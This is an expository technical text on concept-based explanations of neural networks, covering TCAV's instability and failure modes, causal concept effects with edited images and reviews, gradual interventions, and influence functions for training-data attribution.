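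Relying on signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random photos. The variance of the score may not fall, because of inputs whose true derivative is close to zero. In the two-neuron example, the derivative at $(-0.75, 1)$ is exactly zero. If one run produces the CAV $(0.61, 0.79)$, the derivative is about +0.02 and the input counts towards the score, but if the next run produces $(0.59, 0.81)$, the derivative is about −0.02 and it doesn't count. More random photos make these errors smaller, but the derivative is still about as likely to be positive as negative. In most of their experiments, on images, tables and text, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant while that of the CAV fell. They advise splitting the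 random photos among several runs and averaging the scores.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose using all the photos to train one CAV and replacing each photo's yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In the version they consider most principled, photo $x$ contributes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of $S(x)$ across CAVs trained on different samples, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A derivative near zero now contributes about a half. Under their statistical assumptions, the value is the probability that the photo's true derivative is positive.

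This fixes much of the instability, but the graded vote still doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose a photo has a derivative of 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.2. Its vote is $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 0.69. With a hundred times as many photos, $\tau$ shrinks to 0.02 and the vote becomes $\Phi(5)$, which is almost exactly 1, although the derivative is still 0.1. The vote measures how sure we can be of the effect's direction, and with enough photos we can be sure of the direction even when the effect is negligible.

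### Encoded but unused concepts

A layer can contain information about a concept that the rest of the network doesn't use. If the linear classifier behind the CAV can accurately pick out striped photos it has not seen before, the layer's activations must carry some information about stripes. Kim and colleagues found that such classifiers could recognise colours from the activations of any layer, while objects and people were easier to recognise in later layers. Schnoor and colleagues treat the derivative as the test of whether the network also uses the concept for its prediction.

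Schrouff and colleagues tested this on a network whose task did not require one of the concepts being tested. They generated noisy images of red or green bars that were horizontal or vertical, with colour independent of orientation. They trained a small network to recognise orientation, and it classified every test image correctly. Its layers also encoded colour. The TCAV scores for colour were significant in two of the three layers, and the direction of colour's supposed influence changed between layers.

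The likely reason is that a CAV estimated from a few dozen photos is almost never exactly perpendicular to the gradient, as it would have to be for an unused concept to have no effect. The slight overlap gives a small derivative. If the gradient is similar for all the photos, this derivative has the same sign for all of them, and the score is close to 0 or 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, describe an extreme case. In the last layers of two common kinds of network, only an average and a weighted sum remain to be computed, so the gradient is the same for every image and the score must be exactly 0 or 1, whatever the concept. When they ran the TCAV tool from Captum, a popular software library, 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1.

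People want to know whether the network's answer would change if a red bar were green, and for this network it wouldn't. A defender of TCAV could still say that the score was right about the bars, because a tiny push along the colour CAV does change the network's output by a tiny amount.

The repair that Schrouff and colleagues propose is to combine TCAV with Integrated Gradients. They apply Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, and count only the part of the change that lies along the CAV. They call the result integrated conceptual sensitivity. The baseline can be the activations for a black image, or the photo's own activations with a certain amount $\lambda$ of the concept subtracted. With the subtracted baseline, the score for a photo simplifies to

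$$h(a(x)) - h(a(x)-\lambda v),$$

which is the exact change in the output over a step of length $\lambda$. For the two-neuron example with $\lambda = 1$, the score at $(1, -2)$ is −0.88, and the average over the four inputs is 0.57. Averaging sizes instead of signs gave sensible results for the bars, where colour scored close to zero and orientation close to plus or minus 50%.

The simplified formula has no gradient, so we compute it by editing the activations and running the rest of the network, which is an intervention rather than a prediction. This accounts for the curvature in the two-neuron example, but it doesn't settle how large $\lambda$ should be or whether subtracting the CAV removes stripes or something else. The method also worked poorly in large networks when there were few concept photos, because many directions could then separate them from the random photos, and the scores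 shrank towards zero. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept photos helped, mostly in the later layers.

### Concepts that occur together

If most of the striped things in our concept photos are also black and white, the linear classifier can use the colours as well as the stripes, and the CAV will point towards a mixture of the two. A similar problem can arise inside the network when two concepts often occurred together in its training data.

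Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Explainability* with a dataset they built of simple coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on images in which colours, shapes and textures combined freely, and a second on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. Colour was irrelevant to one of the classes, "striped triangles". For this class, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers of the first network, but "red" also had a high score in the second. The second network had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used red. Instead, its CAV for red was closer to its CAV for triangle than in the first network, so the score for red included some of the effect of triangles.

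They recommend checking how similar the CAVs of different concepts are before trusting a score. This check can reveal that two concepts overlap, but not which one the network uses. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) raises a related objection using a network that rates the attractiveness of faces. TCAV ranked arched eyebrows as the most beneficial concept. But make-up can change how eyebrows look, and once the analysis allowed for this, the effect of make-up was larger. TCAV finds each direction from labelled examples without considering whether one concept affects another, so it cannot separate the effect of make-up from that of eyebrows.

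### Other layers, positions and photos

A TCAV score is computed for one layer, and the score for another layer may differ. Nicolson and colleagues found that stripes seemed to raise a ResNet-50's logits for tigers and leopards when tested in a late layer, but not in earlier layers. In their dataset of shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence on it in the next, although both layers clearly encoded the concept.

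To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence and 0 if they split evenly. The average over a selection of classes and concepts was 0.87 for the ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 2.1% of cases, but in 14% the score was 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. So the choice of layer usually doesn't reverse the conclusion, but you can't tell from a single layer whether it would. They recommend testing several layers. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, in which case the scores differ because they measure the influence of different aspects.

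Other researchers have tried to make TCAV scores more consistent across layers. *GCAV* (2025) compresses the CAVs from different layers, aligns them and merges them into one vector. *E-TCAV* (2026) speeds up the calculation with an approximation, and reports more consistent scores within the final block of layers with a different method of finding the CAV. Consistent scores are convenient for users but can still be wrong. If Nicolson and colleagues are right that CAVs from different layers can represent different aspects of a concept, merging them may hide a real difference.

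The position of the concept in the photos also matters. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with stripes only on the left, the CAVs represented stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. This can mislead someone who hasn't noticed that the concept is in the same place in all their examples. But comparing CAVs for different positions showed that the network's response to stripes depended on where they were. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often did no better than a random one.

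Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each of two public image collections, using the same network both times. The two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, even though the linear classifiers worked reasonably well on their own collections. The collections differ in content (12% of the images in one contain dogs, against 0.5% in the other), so the easiest way to separate a concept from everything else may differ too. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using photos that resemble the network's training data.

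They also question whether networks build their classes out of such concepts at all. In one experiment, the explanation for "bathroom" contained toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The network therefore probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first recognising these objects.

The TCAV score depends on the example photos, so someone could also manipulate it by tampering with them. Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that subtle changes to the concept photos can make a relevant concept look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look relevant. An auditor therefore needs to know where the photos came from.

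### A test with known answers

In most of these studies, the correct score is unknown. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem in November 2026 by training classifiers to detect one chosen concept. They used photos of skin lesions and four features doctors look for when diagnosing melanoma, such as pigmentation and visible blood vessels. For each feature, they paired images that differed strongly in that feature but were similar in six others, and trained four classifiers to tell the members of a pair apart. TCAV passed if the target feature scored highest in at least six of eight settings, and if that score differed significantly from those of random CAVs.

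TCAV passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed on one ResNet-50 and all four vision transformers, which work differently from filter-based networks. A rival method, which generates altered images and records how the classifier responds, identified the target in all 16. The researchers also compared melanoma classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. TCAV's concept rankings for these classifiers had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the rival method. Some of this variation might reflect real differences between the classifiers, but the rival method found them much more alike.

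Rahman and colleagues tested their own variant of TCAV and one software package, so other versions might do better. Their alternative to TCAV is also imperfect, because it often changes several features of an image at once.

Another of their results shows how TCAV can pass a test for the wrong reason. An earlier classifier was supposed to detect a bluish veil over the lesion, but the labels were so poor that the images with and without "veil" differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. According to TCAV, the classifier relied on the veil. But the CAV for "veil" was trained on the same poor labels, so it probably pointed towards blood vessels as well.

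### What a score predicts

Strictly, a TCAV score of 0.75 for stripes means only that if we added a tiny multiple of this particular CAV to each zebra photo's activations at the chosen layer and ran the remaining layers, the zebra logit would rise for three quarters of the photos. This prediction is nearly always correct, because it follows from the definition of a derivative. The score doesn't show how much the logit would rise, or for which photos.

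Let $x$ be a photo and $x'$ the same photo with its stripes removed. This edit moves the activations by $d = a(x') - a(x)$, which has a definite length and can point in a different direction for each photo. TCAV replaces all these movements with tiny steps along one shared line. The two-neuron example shows how this can go wrong when the real movement is long. A step may also lead to activations that no photo produces. For example, a layer that ends with ReLUs never produces negative activations, but a step along a CAV can push one below zero.

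The CAV can point in the wrong direction even if the concept photos are good, because the direction that best separates two sets of photos may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose stripes raise only the first of two neurons, while brightness raises both equally. The linear classifier can cancel out brightness by subtracting the second activation from the first. Its CAV then points along $(1, -1)$, although adding stripes would move the activations along $(1, 0)$. If the zebra logit rises with the second neuron and doesn't depend on the first, stripes have no effect on it. But every photo has a negative derivative along the CAV, so the TCAV score is 0, which looks like strong evidence that stripes count against "zebra".

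Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this error with pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp on a medical photo, so each pair gave them the true movement $d$. In every layer they tested, CAVs from linear classifiers were further from $d$ than a simpler vector was. That vector is the average activations of the concept photos minus the average of the others. It also gave better TCAV scores in two of three networks trained on artificial birds, where one body part defined each class. In the third network, all the CAVs did equally well. The averages are also quicker to compute than a classifier. But if the striped things in the concept photos are mostly black and white, the difference between the averages will still contain black and white.

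Paired images solve that problem if the edit changes only the stripes. Comparing the network's logits on the two images then also gives the effect of removing the stripes, without a CAV or a derivative.

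## Measuring the effect of changing a concept

If we compare the outputs on many such pairs and average the differences, we get the causal concept effect, or CaCE. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it for a classifier $f$ and a concept $C$ that is either present or absent:

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\big[f(x)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}_g\big[f(x)\mid do(C=0)\big].$$

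Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images $x$, and $g$ is the process that produces the images. Judea Pearl's notation $do(C=1)$ means making the concept present, rather than selecting images that already have it. For zebras, CaCE is the average "zebra" output when every animal has stripes minus the average when none has. A CaCE of 0.3 means that adding stripes raises the probability of "zebra" by 30 percentage points on average. Anyone with the altered images can check this by running the network on them.

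### A correlation without an effect

Comparing a network's average output on photos with and without a concept can mislead us about the concept's effect. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photos where cars and bicycles often appear together, but which recognises bicycles without using the cars. Editing the cars out hardly changes its "bicycle" output. Yet the average "bicycle" output is higher for photos with cars than for photos without them, because more of the photos with cars contain bicycles.

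They tested the problem on images of a single bar, which was red or green and horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. Suppose that a network recognises the orientation perfectly and ignores the colour, so its "horizontal" output is 1 for horizontal bars and 0 for vertical ones. With 100 bars of each orientation, we get:

| Bars | Horizontal | Vertical | Average "horizontal" output |
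|---|---|---|---|
| Red in the data | 60 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Green in the data | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |
| All 200, recoloured red | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All 200, recoloured green | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the output is 0.2 higher for red bars only because more of them are horizontal. The difference disappears when we compare the same 200 bars in both colours.

The network that Goyal and colleagues trained behaved almost exactly like this. The group comparison gave 0.21, while recolouring the test images gave a CaCE of 0.00. The TCAV score for colour was 0.76, which most users would take as evidence that colour mattered, although the score does not measure a change in output.

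In another training set, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red. This time the network did use colour, with a CaCE of 0.58, and the group comparison gave 1.00. But a perfectly accurate network that ignored colour would have scored 0.98 in the same comparison. When two concepts are so closely linked, we learn almost nothing about which one the network uses by comparing groups.

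### Making the changed images

To measure the effect of gender on a "doctor" classifier, we would need to turn a photo of a male doctor into one of a female doctor with the same clothes and pose. This is much harder than recolouring a bar, which a program can do exactly.

Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a generative model whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder turns such a list back into an image. Their decoder also receives a label for the concept, so they can decode one random list twice, with the concept switched on and then off, and compare the classifier's outputs on the two images. For a particular photo, they encode it, decode it with the concept label flipped, and compare the classifier's outputs on the new image and the original.

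For the bars, where the true effects are known, the method with random lists came close. It gave 0.59 for the effect of 0.58, and 0.44 for another effect of 0.39. But the method that starts from real images, which we need for questions about a particular photo, gave 0.30 and 0.04, so it nearly missed the second effect.

A generative model can also change more than the concept. If it was trained on photos in which cars and bicycles appear together, it may add a car when generating a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class, say from one digit to another, should have a large effect on the classifier, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. Their model passed both checks on coloured digits, where the random label had an effect of 0.003. They caution that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

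Sometimes researchers can change a concept physically. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026), Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable to see how orientation affects CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits an image. CLIP scored the correct description highest when the toy was side-on and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. The object was identical throughout, which no generative model can guarantee, but few concepts can be changed this way.

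### Restaurant reviews, one aspect at a time

People can make the changes themselves when the input is text, as they did for CEBaB, the collection of rewritten restaurant reviews. Abraham and colleagues gave each worker a goal for one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise), such as making the service sound bad. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unmentioned. Five people then labelled every aspect of the edited review, and five gave the whole review a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label for the targeted aspect matched the goal.

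The researchers trained language models to predict the star rating. For a review $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the true effect is the change in the model's output, $f(x')-f(x)$, which is a list of five changes in probability, one for each rating. An explanation method $e$ sees only the original review and must predict this change. Its error is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\text{Dist}\big(f(x')-f(x),\;e(x,c')\big),$$

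where $D$ is the set of pairs and $c'$ is the new value of the aspect. Some methods make no use of $c'$. Abraham and colleagues measured the distance in three ways. Cosine distance considers only the direction of the change, with 0 for a perfect match, 1 for no relation and 2 for the opposite direction. Another measure compares only the sizes, and ordinary Euclidean distance reflects both.

They adapted TCAV to this task by using the directional derivative for each star rating, instead of the share of positive derivatives. They also included a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the same aspect labels as the desired edit and runs the model on that. Here are the errors for BERT, a widely used language model:

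| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Matching real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Deleting the aspect from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Adapted TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The matching review beat most of the explanation methods. The regression, a simple surrogate that predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels, had the lowest combined error. TCAV was no better than random at predicting the direction, and it did equally badly on the three other language models.

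This comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because the baseline has information about whether the aspect gets better or worse, while TCAV's prediction depends only on the review and the aspect. Still, predicting what would happen if the service were worse requires a method that can take "worse" into account. TCAV's combined error was lower than that of random guessing, but a method that always predicted almost no change could achieve this too.

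The human edits also contain errors. One worker wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to express bad ambiance. In the paired version, which was supposed to leave ambiance unmentioned, "hated" became "loved". According to the majority labels, only the ambiance changed, from negative to unmentioned, but the overall rating jumped from one star to five. In 176 pairs of edits, both versions of a review had the same goal, and the ratings in most of these pairs differed by at most one star. This noise limits how low an explanation method's error can go.

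We can also use the star ratings to compare the model with human readers. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average and the readers' by 1.84. The same change in service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98 stars. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but the gap for service shows that a concept can affect a model's ratings more than those of the people whose judgements it was trained to predict.

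### Training a model to predict the changes

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second network on edited reviews, which none of the methods in the table learned from. This proxy starts as a copy of the original model. Given an ordinary review, it is trained to produce the same output as the original model. Given the same review plus a marker such as "service becomes negative", it is trained to produce the output that the original model gives for the edited review. After training, the proxy no longer needs an edited review, so its output is a counterfactual prediction in the strict sense.

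In another version, Wu and colleagues reserve some of the proxy's activations for each aspect instead of using a marker. To make the service negative, they replace the service activations with those from any other review that complains about service. These activations are the proxy's only information about the change, so training pushes it to store information about service there.

The proxies were trained on either 19,684 pairs based on human edits or 74,574 pairs of real reviews that matched on all aspects but one. For BERT, the best earlier method had a combined error of 0.74. The proxies with markers reduced it to 0.63 when trained on matched reviews and to 0.45 when trained on human edits.

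The proxies may have had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of edits that appeared in the test. Wu and colleagues argue that extra data alone can't explain the gain, because the regression on aspect labels hardly improved when they gave it the human edits too (from 0.74 to 0.73). This argument is reasonable, but a regression on four labels can learn little from more data.

They also asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite each review, and ran the original model on the result. With human edits as examples in the prompt, this method performed nearly as well as the proxies, and for one of the four models it beat the version with reserved activations on all three measures. Current language models would probably write better edits. They can still change the tone of a whole review when they should change only what it says about the service, but a person can notice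 this by reading the new review.

A proxy can't be read in this way because it is as large and opaque as the model it imitates. It may correctly predict that bad service would lower the rating by one star, but not show why. Wu and colleagues made some progress on this by applying Integrated Gradients only to the paths that run through the activations for one aspect. For service, this highlighted "friendly" and "waiter" in a sample review, but also "delicious", which has nothing to do with service.

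Later test sets extended the idea to images. FunnyBirds (2023) uses synthetic birds to analyse explanations part by part, and SUB (2025) replaces one attribute with another in synthetic images. Such images differ from the photos that most networks learn from, so Penzel and Denzler prefer to edit real photos, as Rahman and colleagues did in their 2026 melanoma tests.

### Changing a concept by degrees

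CaCE compares two settings of a concept and ignores everything in between. Penzel and Denzler give the example of editing a photo of a young man so that his brown hair turns grey and then white. A network that estimates age may give a higher age when his hair is grey and a lower one again when it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. If the estimates for brown and white hair are the same, comparing only those two shows no effect.

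They therefore change the concept gradually. They use an image-editing model that follows written instructions and has a setting for how closely to follow them. By raising this setting in small steps, they get a series of images in which, for example, a dog's fur slowly darkens. They run the classifier on every image, estimate how fast the output changes at each step, and average the absolute values. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step. The 2025 preprint of their paper shows that with only two settings, the score is the absolute difference between the two outputs. The score therefore extends CaCE for a single image.

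To test the method, the researchers trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photos, another only on dark cats and light dogs, and the third only on light cats and dark dogs. An AI model sorted the photos by fur colour, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They then gradually darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog. As the fur darkened, the network trained on dark cats switched from "dog" to "cat", and the one trained on light cats switched from "cat" to "dog", so both answered according to fur colour rather than the animal. The network trained on ordinary photos kept answering "dog", although its output for "cat" rose. Darkening the background instead had little effect on any of the networks.

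For this dog, the change in answer is more informative than the score. The networks scored almost the same, 0.0099 for the unbiased one and 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones, and all three scores were statistically significant. The unbiased and biased networks differed more clearly when the researchers edited all the dark cats in the test set. The average score was 0.0015 for the unbiased network, and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

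Penzel and Denzler also tested whether the score can identify the photos for which darkening or lightening the fur changes a network's answer. For the biased networks, it was right for 84% and 82% of the photos. Six attribution methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, were right for between 57% and 68%, but they had to be adapted to the task by comparing their maps before and after the edit. The score is computed from the network's outputs on the edited photos, and those outputs already show whether the answer changes, so this result does not show that the score can predict the effect of an edit that nobody has made.

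In another experiment, the same researchers trained networks to tell young faces from old ones and repeatedly measured, during training, how grey hair affected the output for one young person. For two networks of the same design, the effect rose and fell even late in training, although both always classified the unedited photo correctly. A measured concept effect may therefore be out of date after a little more training, like the loan applicant's counterfactual.

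### What unedited data can settle

Without an edited image, we might still be able to work out the answer from ordinary data, meaning images, their concept labels and the classifier's outputs. *From Black-box to Causal-box*, a May 2025 technical report by Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, proves when this is possible. They use "model" to mean the classifier together with the process that produces the people and the photos. They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that produce the same data also give the same answer.

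An example adapted from theirs shows how this can fail. A classifier calls a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. In the data, 60% of smiling people and 30% of the others have high cheekbones. Take someone who is smiling and has high cheekbones. Would the classifier still call the face attractive without the smile? That depends on whether the cheekbones would stay high, and at least two accounts fit the data:

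- A person's cheekbones with a smile and without one are unrelated. The chance that they stay high is then 30%, as for anyone who isn't smiling.
- Only 60% of people ever have high cheekbones. All of them do when they smile, and half of them do otherwise. The chance is then 50%.

(Hwang and colleagues give 20% for the first account, but their stated probabilities imply 30%.) We can't distinguish the two accounts with any amount of ordinary data, because both produce exactly the same percentages.

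Their main theorem is that a class of models that works from labelled concepts gives consistent answers about changing a concept if and only if the classifier uses no other concept that the change would affect. For example, answers about changing smiling are consistent for a classifier that uses smiling and gender, because smiling doesn't affect gender. They become inconsistent if the classifier also uses cheekbones, which smiling does affect. Answers are always inconsistent for classifiers that work directly from pixels, because every concept affects the pixels.

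For ordinary networks, the theorem limits only what we can conclude from unedited data, so it does not conflict with the results for the recoloured bars. In the cheekbone example, the classifier is the same in both accounts, and only the face is uncertain. Someone who has a photo of the same person without the smile can run the classifier on it and get the answer.

To use the theorem, we have to know which other concepts the changed one affects, but we don't need a complete causal diagram. Getting the guarantee can also mean using a less accurate classifier. Hwang and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top, where the digit influenced whether there was a bar. The most accurate of their four classifiers used the digit, the colour and the bar, but estimates of what it would do with a different digit were badly wrong. Estimates for changes of colour, which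 affected nothing else, were right for all four classifiers.

### Should the hair turn grey?

Goyal and colleagues define CaCE as the effect of changing one concept while leaving the others unchanged. Hwang and colleagues let the change affect other concepts too, so adding a smile also changes the cheekbones. The choice between these definitions makes no difference when we make a bar red, but it does when we make a face older.

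Suppose a classifier gives the following probabilities that a person is over 60 (the figures are invented):

| | Brown hair | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|
| Younger face | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Older face | 0.40 | 0.90 |

If we age the face of a young woman with brown hair and keep her hair brown, the output rises by 0.35. This is the effect of age with hair held fixed. But people's hair tends to turn grey as they get older. If hers has an 80% chance of turning grey, the expected output for the older face is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80, a rise of 0.75. This is the total effect, which includes what ageing does to the hair. The effect with hair held fixed also depends on the hair colour, and is 0.55 for a young woman with grey hair. So no single number is "the effect of age", even though we know everything about how this classifier responds to age and hair.

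Which effect we should measure depends on why we are asking. Someone who wonders how the system will treat her when she is old wants the total effect of age. A developer who suspects that the classifier judges age mainly by hair colour wants the effect of age with hair colour held fixed. For hair colour itself, the two effects are the same, because dyeing someone's hair grey doesn't make her face older. Both are 0.30 for the young woman with brown hair.

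Measuring either kind of effect requires more information than the name of the concept. For the total effect, we need to know how ageing changes hair, which is a fact about people that we can't learn by running the classifier. For the effect with other things held fixed, we need a list of those things. If the list includes hair, wrinkles, skin and every other visible sign of age, changing the age leaves the photo unchanged, so the effect is zero for every classifier.

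Whoever makes the edited inputs also makes this choice, sometimes without noticing. The workers who rewrote restaurant reviews for CEBaB were told to hold the other aspects fixed. A diner who had been served terrible food might have been harsher about the waiter too, so CEBaB does not measure how a model's rating would have changed if the meal had been bad. An image-editing model given the instruction "make her older" may turn her hair grey and give her old-fashioned clothes, because most old people in its training photos have both. Ageing causes grey hair but not old-fashioned clothes, so the measured effect is then neither the total effect nor the effect with everything else held fixed.

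Researchers can also build the choice into the model. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) propose networks that reason through human concepts arranged according to their causal links in the real world. They report that these networks respond better to interventions than standard ones and are just as accurate. If the network has a link from age to grey hair, changing the age can also change the hair, unless the user holds the hair constant. But if the link is wrong, the network's answer will be based on a mistaken theory of ageing.

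## Influence functions: the effect of removing a training example

Measuring a concept's effect can show that a zebra classifier relies on dry grass, but not how it learned to. The likely cause is the training photos, and the most direct check is to remove some of them and retrain. In leave-one-out retraining, we delete one example, train a new network from scratch on the rest, and measure how much a chosen output changes, such as the loss on a test photo. Measuring every example's effect this way would require training one network per example.

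An influence function predicts how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) reports that, for a small model built for the Ariel space mission, a full set of about 34,000 leave-one-out runs would have taken roughly 24 hours, while the influence calculation took 1 minute and 15 seconds. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, mostly for very small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning.

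### From a removal to a slope

Let $w$ again be the list of example weights, with 1 for in and 0 for out. (To avoid confusion, we now call the network's own weights its parameters, written $\theta$.) An example can also have a weight in between. At 0.9, its loss counts for 90% as much as before. The output $f(w)$ then changes gradually as the weight falls, and the influence of example $i$ is the slope at the full dataset, where every weight is 1:

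$$I_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

To predict the effect of removing the example, we assume this slope stays constant as the example's weight goes from 1 to 0, which gives a change of $-I_i$. We used the same approximation earlier for the grey square, with pixels instead of a training example.

There is a formula for the slope if training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss, and if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. At that point the gradients of all $n$ examples cancel out:

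$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla L(z_j,\hat\theta)=0 .$$

Now let the weight of example $i$ change by a small amount $\delta$. This adds $\frac{\delta}{n}g_i$ to the sum, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss. The parameters must move by some amount $\Delta$ to restore the balance. For a small move, the average gradient changes by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. So

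$$H\Delta+\frac{\delta}{n}g_i\approx 0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta\approx-\frac{\delta}{n}H^{-1}g_i .$$

Finally, let $q$ be the gradient of the output we care about with respect to the parameters. Multiplying $q$ by the movement per unit of weight gives

$$I_i=-\frac1n\,q^\top H^{-1}g_i .$$

The training gradient $g_i$ describes how strongly, and in which direction, training on the example moves the parameters. It is usually large for examples that the model fits badly. The query gradient $q$ describes how much a small change in each parameter changes the output.

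The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang interpret it as the resistance of the other training examples. Removing one example won't move the parameters far in a direction that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. But even an example with a weak pull on the parameters can have a large effect in a direction that the other examples hardly constrain. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ divides the pull in each direction by the resistance in that direction.

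Koh and Liang also showed what goes wrong without the Hessian. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image of a 7 seems to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 seems to hurt, when in fact many of the harmful images were 7s.

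### The mean of four numbers

Suppose the training set is 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with a loss of $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$ on each example $x$. The mean, 6, minimizes the average loss. The second derivative of this loss is 1, so $H=1$. The output is $\theta$ itself, so $q=1$. For the example 12, the gradient is $6-12=-6$ and the influence is $-\frac14\times(-6)=1.5$, so the predicted change in $\theta$ from removing it is −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

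For a group, the method adds up the predictions for its members:

| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 12 | −1.5 | −3 |

The slope is correct at $w=1$, but it gets steeper as the weight falls. If the value 12 has weight $w$, the mean is $(12+12w)/(3+w)$, and its slope rises from 1.5 at $w=1$ to about 2.67 at $w=0$. Reducing the weight to 0.9 changes the mean by −0.154, close to the predicted −0.15. The error becomes serious only for larger reductions in weight.

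The formula calculates the mean's resistance to change from all four numbers, although only three remain after we remove 12, and only two after we also remove 6. Multiplying the predicted change of −1.5 by 4/3 gives the correct −2 for the first case, and multiplying it by 4/2 gives the correct −3 for the second. In general, removing $k$ of $n$ numbers changes the mean by $n/(n-k)$ times the predicted amount. This factor is almost exactly 1 when we remove one example out of 50,000, but it is 4/3 when we remove a quarter of the data and 2 when we remove half.

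The last row also shows that the two removals interact. Removing 6 on its own has no effect because 6 is the mean. Once 12 has been removed, the mean is 4, and removing 6 lowers it to 3. Even adding up the true effects of the two separate removals would therefore give the wrong answer. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) stresses that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences only under the approximation, not under real retraining. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, note that these sums can over-count near-duplicates.

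### The first comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images and chose a test image that it got wrong. They then took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on the loss for that image, and removed each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The derivation applies to this model because its loss is convex.

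They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, for which the derivation does not strictly hold. The correlation between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images was 0.86. But this was an easier test than retraining from scratch without each image, because each run started from the trained network's parameters.

In one use of the method, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. From a training set of about 20,000 patients, they removed 20 children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then made mistakes on many children in the test set. Its coefficients didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when the researchers computed each training patient's influence on one of these mistakes,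 the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

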